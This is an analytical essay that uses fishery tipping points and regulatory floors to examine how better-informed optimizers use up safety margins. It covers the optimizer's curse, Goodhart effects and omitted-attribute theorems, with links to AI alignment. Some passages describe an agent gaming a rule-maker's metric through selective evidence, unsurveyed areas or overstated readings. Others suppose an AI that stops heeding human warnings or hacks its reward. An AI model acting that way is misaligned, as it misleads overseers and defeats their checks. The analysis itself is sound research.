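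All the models fitted well, because they look almost identical near the stock's normal size. Boettiger and colleagues compared them using three statistical scores that reward fit and penalize complexity. The Ricker model was clearly best on two of the scores, and the third hardly distinguished between the candidates. But when they used the Ricker model to set catches in 100 simulated fisheries, the catches consistently pushed the stock past its threshold, and it crashed.

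An alternative method, a Gaussian process, estimates the growth curve directly from the data, and its uncertainty increases at stock sizes that nobody has observed. A fishery managed with this method earned nearly as much as it would have with perfect knowledge, and the stock never crossed the threshold. The method succeeded without locating the threshold because its estimates allowed for the possibility that small stocks don't grow normally. In this case, the better method made the agent more careful because the objective was the total catch over many years, and a crash would have ended the catch.

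Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, has long argued that managers should fish a new stock down to very low levels and then let it recover, since this would teach them much more about how it grows. Boettiger and colleagues agree that managers would learn more this way, but consider it a "rather risky policy" if the stock might have a tipping point.

### Learning from a new low

*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) works out how far an agent should take this risk. The agent draws on a reserve that also rises and falls at random. The threshold is fixed, but the agent knows only how probable each position is. If the reserve touches the threshold, the agent has to continue with a permanently worse system. The agent tries to maximize its total gains over time, giving less weight to later gains.

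The agent's decisions depend on the current reserve and the lowest level it has ever reached. If the reserve has fallen to 50 without collapsing, it is safe as long as it stays above 50, but the agent learns nothing new about the threshold while it does. The agent learns more only when the reserve falls to a new low, and any new low could cause the collapse.

Let F(m) be the probability that the threshold is below m. For a stock that has survived a low of m, the risk of collapse on the way down to a new low m′ is

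1 − F(m′)/F(m)

In the example with 100 units, F(50) is 0.84 and F(45) is 0.69. An agent who knows its stock has survived at 50 therefore faces an 18% risk of collapse in going down to 45, compared with 31% for someone who doesn't know about the earlier low. The same knowledge lowers the level that carries a 5% risk from 56.45 to about 48.4.

A rule-maker who saw the same low could do the same calculation. ICES does something similar when it sets the whiting limit at the smallest size from which the stock has recovered. So a new low gives the agent an advantage only if the agent measures the low more accurately than the rule-maker does, or if the low happens somewhere the metric doesn't cover. The agent doesn't have to cause the low, since a bad year can push the stock to a new minimum and show that it survives there.

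What Décamps and colleagues recommend at a record low depends on how low the record is and on what a collapse would leave behind:

- If the record is already below a certain level, which they calculate, the agent should let the reserve grow and take only what rises above a higher limit. The lower the record, the lower this limit can be.
- If the record is above the calculated level, and the agent would want to keep no more than that level after a collapse, it should draw the reserve down to the calculated level in one go. If this causes a collapse, the agent has taken nothing that it would have wanted to leave.
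- If the record is above the calculated level, but the agent would want to keep a larger reserve after a collapse, no best policy exists. Ideally the agent would draw down to the calculated level at once but stop at the threshold if it got there first. It can't, because it doesn't know where the threshold is. By drawing continuously at a faster and faster rate it can get as close as it likes to the ideal result, but never reach it.

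In the last situation, an agent that cares only about its takings should search for the threshold as fast as possible, even though the search may destroy the system. The model includes no regulator and nobody else who depends on the reserve, so it describes what such an agent would want to do, but not whether others would stop it.

But more exact knowledge can also lead to a larger reserve. Décamps and colleagues compare their uncertain agent with one that knows the threshold is exactly at the record low. The informed agent lets the reserve grow larger before taking anything, because a fall back to the record low would certainly cause a collapse. The uncertain agent might survive such a fall, so it is less cautious.

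### Crossings that show late

In this model the agent notices a collapse immediately. Décamps and colleagues cite two other models, one by Liski and Salanié and one by Guillouet and Martimort, in which nobody can observe the crossing and the catastrophe follows after a delay.

The stock of 100 units behaves in much the same way. If θ is 40 and fishing stops at 38, the stock takes about 14 years to fall to 30. With the default σ of 0.20 that ICES uses for whiting, that fall is little more than one standard error of a single assessment. For much of that time, a rule-maker could reasonably believe that the stock had survived a new low and that the threshold must be below 38. The formula for the risk of a new low would then understate the risk, because it is based on the assumption that a system that has crossed its threshold has visibly collapsed.

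A delay helps whoever can first tell a slowly shrinking stock from a slowly growing one. Near the threshold the two look so alike that the agent would need very precise measurements or another sign, such as a lack of young fish. It would also need a reason to look, which a fleet that plans to leave the fishery within ten years may not have, because it could take its full catch and be gone before anyone noticed the decline.

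### A learned policy that kept its distance

An agent that benefits from the system's survival can use its knowledge to protect the buffer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) simulated an ecosystem whose environment deteriorates a little every year, moving the ecosystem towards a tipping point. A manager can pay to slow or reverse the deterioration. Each year's reward is the benefit from the ecosystem, which is proportional to its state, minus the cost of the action, which rises with the square of the effort.

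They compared two managers. One followed a rule of thumb that exactly cancels each year's deterioration. The other was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions in the simulator and adjusted its policy to increase its total reward. Nobody gave it the equations or the position of the tipping point.

The rule of thumb kept conditions constant but left the ecosystem close to the tipping point, and random shocks eventually pushed most of the 100 simulated runs across it. The trained agent moved the ecosystem further from the tipping point. Its average yearly reward was lower at first and overtook that of the rule of thumb only after about 200 time steps. When a run crossed the tipping point anyway, the agent usually increased its effort enough to bring the ecosystem back, and it gave up on only 3 of the 100 runs.

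The rule of thumb was a fairly weak baseline. It used the exact rate of deterioration, which real managers wouldn't know, but it didn't adjust to the state of the ecosystem. A simple rule that spent more near the tipping point might have closed much of the gap.

The reward probably mattered as much as the learning. In Boettiger and colleagues' simulated fishery, only the catch counted, so the best policy for a stock that had fallen below its threshold was to catch all the remaining fish at once. The trained agent's reward depended on the state of the ecosystem, so it spent heavily to rescue runs that had fallen below the threshold.

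The agent had also learned under conditions that no real manager has. During training, a collapse only reduces simulated reward and the simulator then restarts, so an agent can cross the threshold as often as it needs to. This avoids the danger in Walters's proposal, but the agent learns only where the simulator's threshold is. If the designers built the simulator from data like those of Boettiger and colleagues, the simulator might not have a threshold at all.

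## How better knowledge uses up the margin at one threshold

An agent can use up the margin only if it knows where the threshold lies, has a reason to draw the stock down as far as it can, and has a way to act on its knowledge without breaking the rule.

### Why the agent stops at the floor

In the example with 100 units, the agent gains from every unit it draws. If it stopped at 60, with the floor at 56.45, it could take another 3.55 units and still comply. The same reasoning applies to any stopping point above the floor, so the agent's best permitted choice is to stop at the floor. This is true whatever the agent knows about the threshold, unless it stops gaining from extra units before it reaches the floor. For example, a fleet with buyers for only 30 units would leave the stock at 70, and the floor would make no difference.

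An agent that has reached the floor also gains one more unit of catch for each unit by which the rule-maker lowers it. Economists call this gain per unit the *shadow price* of the constraint, the most that someone would pay per unit to have it relaxed. So a fleet at the floor has a reason to pay for research that might lower it.

The alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more worrying version of the same point, which he calls "edge instantiation". Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes the hypothesis that the best solution by almost any formal goal lies at an extreme that people would find bizarre. An agent told to fill a cauldron might flood the whole workplace, if more water counts as better. Suppose its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The best remaining solution lies at another extreme, in which the agent moves less than 50 kilograms itself but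 builds other machines that flood the workplace.

Giving an agent a limited goal doesn't necessarily stop it from doing more than the goal seems to require. An agent that only wants a cauldron to be full, and gets no reward for extra water, could still keep refilling it to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Similarly, a fleet that needs only 40 units in its freezers might take 43.55 in case some spoil.

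For a simple gain like the fleet's, the best point lies on the limit by arithmetic. It is still a conjecture that advanced AI systems would find extremes as strange as the flooded workplace. But a floor doesn't depend on the agent's restraint, because the rule-maker expects the agent to go right to the floor and sets it at a level the rule-maker considers safe. This works as long as the agent can't move the floor or go around it.

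### Acting on the knowledge

Suppose the agent knows that θ is exactly 40, while the rule-maker still estimates it at 40 with a σ of 10. Under a fixed-floor rule with an accurate metric, the agent stops at 56.45, as it would without this knowledge. It knows there are 16.45 units between the floor and the threshold, but the rule prevents it from using them.

An own-belief rule would let it take most of them. Such rules exist. For example, bank regulators have let large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they need.

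A fixed floor can also come down if the rule-maker accepts evidence from the agent. Suppose the fleet pays for two independent studies of the threshold, each with a standard error of 10, and they give estimates of 30 and 50. Averaged with the rule-maker's own estimate, they again give 40, but the standard error falls from 10 to 5.77. The floor drops from 56.45 to 49.5, legitimately, because the rule-maker now knows more.

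If the fleet submits only the study that found 30, the combined estimate is 35 with a standard error of 7.07, and the floor drops to 46.6. The rule-maker still calculates a 5% risk, but using all three estimates, the risk is about 12.5%. The fleet hasn't lied or broken any rule, and the study it submitted may have been sound.

Finally, the agent may be able to draw on something the metric doesn't cover. Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that optimizing some variables tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. For instance, an AI system that maximized human safety and nothing else would reduce human freedom to zero.

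Suppose that 15 of a stock's 100 units live in a bay that nobody surveys, and that the rule-maker adds 15 to every survey result. The fleet fishes the surveyed waters until the metric shows 56.45, then empties the bay, which lowers the stock to 41.45 but leaves the metric at 56.45. An agent that knows θ is 40 can use this loophole safely, at least until the next bad year. With only the rule-maker's information, it would face a 44% risk of collapse, and it would leave the bay alone if it stood to lose enough from a collapse.

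### The same 5% with a smaller margin

Now suppose that the rule is an own-belief rule, and that the agent's estimate is 40 with a standard error of 2. To keep its own probability of collapse at 5%, it has to stop at

40 + 1.645 × 2 = 43.29

The agent draws 56.71 units instead of 43.55, which uses up 13.16 of the 16.45 units in the margin, or 80%. When the two estimates agree, an agent with standard error s uses up a share of 1 − s/σ. The agent accepts the same 5% risk as the rule-maker did, but it leaves a smaller margin because the margin is proportional to the standard error.

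If the agent's standard error is correct, the 5% risk of collapse is accurate. Over many stocks like this one, agents following the own-belief rule would cause a collapse about as often as agents stopping at a fixed floor. But the stocks that survive would usually have a smaller buffer under the own-belief rule. The fixed floor leaves an average buffer of 16.45 units, though this varies a lot from stock to stock. The own-belief rule leaves an average of 3.29, and hardly ever more than 8.

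The standard error may also be wrong. If the agent believes its error is 2 but it is really 6, a margin of 3.29 units is only 0.55 standard errors, and the risk of collapse is about 29%. A rule-maker who understated σ by the same factor would run the same risk, but overlooked errors don't usually grow in proportion to the ones already counted. The agent in this example missed a source of error worth 5.7 units (because 2² + 5.7² is about 6²). If the rule-maker had missed the same source, its risk would have risen from 5% to only 7.6%. Overconfidence is more dangerous for the agent here because its better knowledge led it to keep a smaller margin. A large margin gives some protection against errors nobody thought of, although its designers calculated it for a different purpose.

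An agent can also become overconfident by choosing between estimates. Arbital points out that an agent designed to be satisfied with "good enough" may still go to an extreme if just one step in its reasoning maximizes something. Picking a model could be such a step. Say the agent has five independent estimates of the threshold, each with an honest standard error of 2, and adopts whichever gives the lowest threshold, since this permits the largest catch. The risk that the chosen estimate is too low by more than 3.29 units is

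1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

Anyone who checked the model it chose would find nothing wrong with it. They would have to know about the other four.

### Bad years

None of these figures accounts for shocks. If θ is exactly 40 and a bad year removes 8 units, a stock of 43.29 falls to 35.29 and collapses, while a stock of 56.45 falls to 48.45 and recovers. In the first case the agent had an exactly correct estimate and followed the rule, but it had already taken the units that would have absorbed the shock.

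Without shocks, the two rules were equally safe. If we don't know the threshold θ, a loss of 8 units at the fixed floor has about a 20% chance of causing a collapse, which happens if θ is above 48.45. Under the own-belief rule, the same loss causes a collapse about 99% of the time.

A more careful agent would include shocks in its calculation, and arguably the own-belief rule requires this, since it limits the probability of collapse from any cause. Suppose that the yearly shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, independent of the error in the threshold. The variances add, so the margins become

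agent: 1.645 × √(2² + 8²) = 13.6

rule-maker: 1.645 × √(10² + 8²) = 21.1

The agent now stops at 53.6, and the rule-maker's floor is 61.1. The agent uses up 36% of the margin instead of 80%. Learning more wouldn't help it much, because it would need a margin of 13.2 units even if it knew the threshold exactly.

This is much safer than stopping at 43.29. The agent's stopping point and the rule-maker's floor both carry a 5% risk of collapse in the first year, but the agent's risk adds up faster over time. If the stock returns to its stopping point before each new shock, and each year's shock is independent of the others, the risk of collapse over ten years is about 38% at the agent's stopping point and about 21% at the rule-maker's floor. Most of the agent's risk comes from the weather, which brings a new risk every year. Much of the rule-maker's risk comes from not knowing the threshold, which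 doesn't change, so a stock that survives the first few years at the floor probably has a fairly low threshold. A one-year tolerance therefore favours the better-informed agent, and a rule-maker who cares about the next decade should set a tolerance for the whole decade.

### When the floor is too low

If the threshold is 60, the fixed floor of 56.45 doesn't protect the stock. But under the own-belief rule, an agent that estimates the threshold at 60 with a standard error of 2 has to stop at 63.29, which is 6.84 units above the fixed floor. In this case the stock probably survives because the agent knew more.

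If the rule-maker's σ of 10 and the agent's own standard error are both correct, the own-belief rule takes the agent below the fixed floor of 56.45 about 91% of the time and stops it earlier about 9% of the time. Those 9% include nearly all the cases in which the fixed floor would have failed. If the agent instead treats the floor as a minimum and uses its better knowledge only to stop earlier, the risk of collapse falls from 5% to about 0.5%, ignoring shocks.

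A fixed-floor rule doesn't require an agent to stop early, so whether the agent stops early depends on what it would lose. In the model by Décamps and colleagues, an agent that knows the critical level exactly builds a larger reserve when that level is higher, but only up to a point. If the critical level is high enough, the best policy is to draw the reserve straight down to it and accept the collapse.

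The agent protects the reserve only if the reserve's expected yearly growth at the critical level exceeds the yearly interest on the value of the income the agent would still have after a collapse. With growth of 3 units a year and interest of 5%, for example, that value must be below 60 units. So an agent that learns the threshold is at a stock level of 60 rather than 40 may fish the stock out, if holding so much in reserve isn't worthwhile. A warning would work on a fleet that depends on this one stock, but perhaps not on one that can easily move to another.

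### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how people behave when they know a threshold exactly and when they don't. They put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 50 groups of ten. Each student could buy poker chips for a common pool, up to 10 at €0.10 each and up to 10 more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each group member, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The chips stand for restraint, such as cutting emissions, so a group that buys more chips than the threshold requires has a buffer.

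In one version, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computerized spinning wheel drew it from a range around 150 after the students had decided. The students could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount beforehand, but neither was binding.

Game theory predicts that, once the group total is within the range, a selfish player will buy another expensive chip only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, and will otherwise prefer to let the others pay. Each extra chip lowers the buyer's expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range, and also brings the €0.05 payment. A chip priced at €1 is therefore worth €1.55 to the buyer when the range is 10 chips wide, but only €0.80 when it is 20 chips wide.

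| Possible thresholds | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | None for certain, one with a 7% chance |

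The results changed abruptly between a width of 10 and a width of 20, as predicted. With a range of 140 to 160, the best group bought 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold. When the students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, but only 18% did when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In an earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the same two researchers had found that uncertainty about the location of the threshold made cooperation collapse, but uncertainty about how bad the loss would be did not.

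These groups did better with more exact knowledge, which seems to contradict the worry about margins, but they failed under uncertainty because each player paid the full price of a chip and received only a tenth of the benefit. With a range of 100 to 200, an additional expensive chip was worth €2 to the group, twice its price. A single owner would have bought all 200. The experiment is therefore good evidence about fleets or countries that share a stock, but weaker evidence about one agent that decides alone. It also didn't include a better-informed player, since everyone in a group had the same information.

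It does show where people stop when they know a limit. The average total was 150.9 chips for a threshold of 150, which left almost no buffer, and two of the ten groups fell short. In this game, a group that was sure of reaching 150 had no reason to add more chips, because nothing could remove them from the pool afterwards.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which some groups learned more about the threshold halfway through a game. In the experiment, 240 people in Western Australia played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account each round. If the account ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only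 that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to $84–156 or to $108–132.

On average, groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, against 42% for groups that stayed uncertain. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds to $84–156 didn't help (38%). Those groups paid in slightly more, but the new range excluded the low thresholds they might have reached. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%. With only ten groups in each version, that improvement could be due to luck, but the rise in payments during the second half of the game was statistically significant.

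In the $108–132 version, a group would have been safe if it contributed $132, or $22 per player, only $2 more than each player's share of the expected threshold. At a total of $120, each player would have $20 left and a 50% chance of losing 90% of it, for an expected payout of $11. At $132, each would keep $18 for certain. Only two of the ten groups reached $132, and the average total was $124. Hurlstone and colleagues had calculated that self-interested players would stop at about $125. The groups used better information to get closer to the threshold's likely position, but most didn't pay the small extra amount that would have made them safe.

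### Is an unused margin wasted?

If the threshold is 40 and the agent knows it, the fish between 43.29 and 56.45 may seem to serve no purpose. The rule-maker left them in the water because it didn't know the threshold, and it would lower the floor itself if it had the agent's evidence. Taking them increases the catch by 30%. On this view, an agent that uses up the margin harms nobody and corrects a wasteful rule.

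This is a good objection, but the extra catch adds risk, even by the agent's own estimate. At 56.45, an agent with a standard error of 2 is more than eight standard errors above its estimate of the threshold, so its risk of causing a collapse is practically zero. Moving to 43.29 raises the risk in this case to 5%, although the agent's tolerance hasn't changed. On average, the agent gains 263 units of catch for each collapse it causes.

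Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a collapse costs. Let L be the cost, in units of catch, and let f(x) be the probability that drawing one more unit from a stock of size x causes the collapse. An agent that wants the greatest expected benefit should keep drawing until

L × f(x) = 1

For an agent with an estimate of 40 and a standard error of 2, this gives the stopping points below. They account for only one year of the earlier shocks, which have a standard deviation of 8.

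| Cost of a collapse | Best stopping point without shocks | Best stopping point with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 44.9 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 units | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| 10,000 units | 47.8 | 69.0 |

Without shocks, the objection is largely right. Even if a collapse caused a loss of a hundred times the original stock, a well-informed owner should draw the stock down to 47.8, and more than half the original margin would be waste. With shocks, the opposite can be true. If a collapse causes a loss of 1,000 units, the best stopping point is 63.0, above both the original floor and the rule-maker's floor of 61.1 that allows for shocks. In that case, the rule-maker's margin was too small even for someone who knows almost exactly where the threshold is.

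The agent and everyone else may also be on different rows of the table, because a collapse may harm others as well as the agent. A fleet that would lose 100 units of future catch should stop at 54.6. If a collapse would also ruin coastal towns and other species, for a total loss of 10,000 units, everyone together would want the fleet to stop at 69.0. The fleet would get all of the extra catch, while other people would bear most of the risk. "Harms nobody" would be true only if the agent bore all the losses from a collapse or the risk were really zero.

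All of this assumes that the standard error of 2 is correct. An agent whose true error is 6 can report the same estimate and also claim an error of 2, and a rule-maker who sees only the report can't tell that the agent is overconfident. If half of the agents that report an error of 2 are overconfident in this way, the average risk under the own-belief rule is about 17%, even without shocks. To find out which agents to trust, the rule-maker would have to compare many of their past estimates with the true thresholds, but the exact threshold of most systems becomes known only when they collapse.

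## Choosing the places where the metric is wrong

Now suppose everyone knows the threshold is exactly 40, but the metric has a standard error of 10. The floor is again 56.45, but it now applies to the metric's reading. A stock with that reading again has a 5% chance of actually being below 40.

That 5% risk holds if the agent's choice of stock has nothing to do with the error. If the agent knows where the metric reads too high and chooses a stock there, the risk can be close to 100% under the same rule.

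### A hundred stocks

Imagine 100 separate stocks of 100 units, all with a threshold of 40. The metric is accurate while a stock is large. As a stock shrinks, the remaining fish gather in places that the survey covers too heavily or too lightly, so near the floor the reading is too high by some amount e (or too low, if e is negative). The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The agent may fish a stock until its reading falls to 56.45, which leaves 56.45 − e units in the water, so the stock collapses if e is more than 16.45.

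An agent that picks a stock at random and fishes it down to the floor has a 5% chance of causing a collapse. But the chance that the metric overstates at least one of the 100 stocks by more than 16.45 units is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The largest of 100 such errors averages about 25 units. An agent that knows where the fish will gather can predict which stock will have this error, and it has a reason to fish there because the metric will permit the largest catch.

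| Stock | Where the agent stops | Catch | Fish left | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | At the measured floor | 43.55 on average | 56.45 on average | 56.45 |
| Most overstated | At the measured floor | About 69 | About 31 | 56.45 |
| Most overstated | Just above the threshold | Almost 60 | Just over 40 | About 65 |

An agent that doesn't care about collapse takes about 69 units and leaves the stock well below its threshold. An agent that wants to come back next year stops when the stock is just above the threshold of 40. The metric then reads about 65, so this agent seems to leave 9 units more than the rule requires and a buffer of 25 units above the threshold. The actual buffer is almost zero, and a slightly bad year would cause a collapse.

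The risk depends on how selective the agent can be. If it fishes all 100 stocks down to the floor, five collapse on average, as the rule-maker intended. If it fishes only the 50 most overstated stocks, the same five collapse, and the rate doubles to 10%. If it needs only five stocks and picks the five most overstated, about four of them collapse. A rule-maker who tested the floor only on fleets that fish every stock would see the intended 5% collapse rate and miss this risk.

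The agent doesn't need to know the errors exactly. Suppose its guesses have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true errors, and it fishes the stock with the highest guess. The expected overstatement is then about 12.5 units, and the risk of collapse is about 33%.

### The optimizer's curse

If the errors were present from the start, an agent could end up at the most overstated stock without knowing anything about the errors. For example, a company that sees only the official readings might send its boats to the stock with the highest one. Because the stocks are all the same size, that stock is also the most overstated.

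Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts, named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too high. Ben-Haim gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019). The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen option's overestimate is at least as large as the truly best option's, which is zero on average.

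With equally good options and independent normal errors, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard errors for three options, 1.54 for ten, and 2.5 for the hundred stocks. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for thirty options.

The optimizer's curse is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are spaced one standard error apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 standard errors, compared with 0.85 when the true values are equal (Smith and Winkler, 2007, *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*). Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, so it overstated how much these differences reduce the curse.

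Suppose the true sizes of the 100 fish stocks vary with a standard deviation of 30 units. The stock with the highest reading then ranks first mostly because it is large, and the expected overstatement of its size drops from 25 units to about 8. If the company fishes this stock down to the floor, the risk of collapse is still about 19%.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026) attributes the problem to the overoptimistic estimate rather than the decision. The company's choice may well be the best one given its information. In many decisions, an overoptimistic estimate leads only to disappointment. Under a floor, though, the reading also determines how much the company may take, so an overoptimistic estimate can itself cause the collapse.

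With better knowledge, the agent avoids the curse and is no longer disappointed, but the rule-maker is still affected. A careful agent that knows the errors won't cross the threshold by mistake, but it will still prefer an overstated stock to an accurately measured one of the same size. Each unit of overstatement, up to 16.45, lets it legally catch one more unit without causing a collapse.

An optimizer has less to choose from when the stocks share errors. If the same faulty net inflates every reading, no stock is a better target than another. If half the variance of the errors is common to all the stocks, the chance that at least one stock is overstated by more than 16.45 units drops from 99.4% to about 56%. But when the shared error is large, many stocks are in danger at once.

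### Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic model, a regulator permits every state in which the metric is above some level, which is the same kind of rule as a floor. They distinguish four effects:

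- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high reading also selects for error. This is what happens to the company that goes to the highest reading.
- **Extremal.** Optimization pushes the system into unusual states, where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. This happens if scientists calibrated a survey on large stocks and the fish behave differently in small ones.
- **Causal.** The regulator's own intervention changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a regulator who uses wind measurements to place windmills, which then slow the wind. Nothing in the 100 stocks corresponds to this.
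- **Adversarial.** An agent with different goals exploits the regulator's metric. The agent that knows the errors and wants the largest catch belongs here.

The effects often occur together. In the example, the adversarial agent does its damage by exploiting an extremal error, because the readings are wrong only when a stock is small.

Yudkowsky calls the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's curse". According to Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an agent that optimizes a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy is too high, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. The same concern motivates experiments on reward hacking, in which AI systems exploit flaws in how they are scored.

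The search also favours the stocks with the worst measurements. Suppose ten of the 100 stocks have surveys with a standard error of 30, and the rule-maker hasn't noticed. Then there is about a 90% chance that the most overstated stock is one of those ten.

Arbital also argues that an agent's caution can disappear as it learns. For example, a fleet that will lose its licence if the next survey reads below the floor leaves some extra fish while it can't predict the reading. Once it knows the survey's route and equipment well enough to predict the reading, it no longer needs to. The extra fish also protected the stock from errors in the metric, but the fleet left them only because it was unsure what the survey would read. Arbital's own example is an AI system that heeds human warnings because it is unsure how its formal goal applies. It stops heeding them once it has worked out the goal, even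 if the designers defined the goal wrongly.

Arbital concedes that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions under which the curse occurs. If the goal and the metric are jointly normal and positively correlated, for instance, choosing the option with the highest metric reading is still the best way to get a high value of the goal.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of pushing a metric further depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The number of stocks searched also matters. With normal errors, choosing among 10,000 stocks instead of 100 raises the expected largest overstatement only from 25 to about 39 units. With the heavy-tailed Student's t errors used earlier, it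 rises from about 36 to about 174. A stock overstated by 174 units would still read above the floor when it was empty.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. Selecting for an ever higher metric then drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a *lighter* tail. So a metric that reads too high precisely when the stock is small may be a bad one even if its errors aren't heavy-tailed.

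These results describe selection for ever higher readings, whereas a floor only requires the reading to stay above one level. They also don't cover hostile agents, which Majka and El-Mhamdi name as a subject for further work. An agent that already knows the metric's errors can find a large error without pushing the metric to an extreme.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance at what point optimizing a proxy becomes harmful, because that would require knowing how the proxy differs from a goal that nobody can write down. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimization, for example by stopping training early to leave a safety margin. This seems sensible, but if we really have no idea where optimization becomes harmful, we can't say how large the margin should be.

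### Attributes left out of the objective

A metric can also leave something out entirely, as in the earlier example where a fleet emptied an unsurveyed bay. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about such omissions. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them.

They illustrate it with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement.

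Suppose, for convenience, that revenue and engagement both start at 1 and diversity and well-being both start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are zero, revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the total is 14.1, less than at the start. The system's own score, revenue plus engagement, rises throughout from 2 to 14.1, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

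Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from an omitted attribute and use it to raise one that counts. Their main theorem goes further. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the person below it, if these assumptions hold:

- The person always wants more of every attribute, and the robot's objective always rises with the attributes it includes.
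- All the attributes draw on a limited resource, so that at the limit, more of one means less of another.
- The robot keeps going until its objective is as high as possible.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact, for every level of utility.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

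The fourth assumption is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, the robot could pursue some incomplete objective without limit while repeatedly returning the person to an acceptable state.

The first result fits the bay well, since the fleet left no fish there. The main theorem fits less well. A bay can't hold fewer than zero fish, so the loss is limited, though it could include the collapse of the whole stock. The second assumption may also fail in practice. Some things people care about don't compete with the objective, so an agent has no reason to use them up.

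The theorem also doesn't cover the 100 stocks. In that example, each unit of catch near the floor lowers the reading by one unit, so the agent can't reduce the stock without lowering the reading. The metric is wrong only in its starting level. The bay was worse in this respect, because emptying it didn't change the reading at all.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this problem. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, which is roughly what the penalties on side effects were meant to achieve, but someone would have to know what those attributes are. Or the person could keep revising the objective. This guarantees an improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. A yearly survey would be frequent enough for a fleet that needs a decade to empty a bay, but not for one that needs a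 month. If the robot might behave in the worst possible way, the safest choice is to switch it off at once.

### Northern cod

Something similar happened with northern cod before the fishery closed in 1992. In 1999, the fisheries scientists Rose and Kulka reported that commercial catch rates had risen while the stock was collapsing. The remaining cod had gathered in a small part of their former range, and the boats had followed them. The assessment model used these catch rates without accounting for these movements.

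A catch rate measures how dense the fish are where the boats go. Suppose 100 units of cod are spread evenly over 100 squares of sea. If the stock falls to 30 units and the fish gather in 30 squares, boats that follow them catch as much per haul as before. A metric based on these hauls would still read 100, which is 70 units too high. A margin of 16.45 doesn't help much against an error that large, and the error grows as the stock shrinks.

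Research vessels, by contrast, didn't seek out the densest fish. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of survey tows that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. The share that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992 and only then dropped to zero. A few places therefore still had plenty of fish almost until the end, and a fleet that could find them saw little sign of trouble in its own catches.

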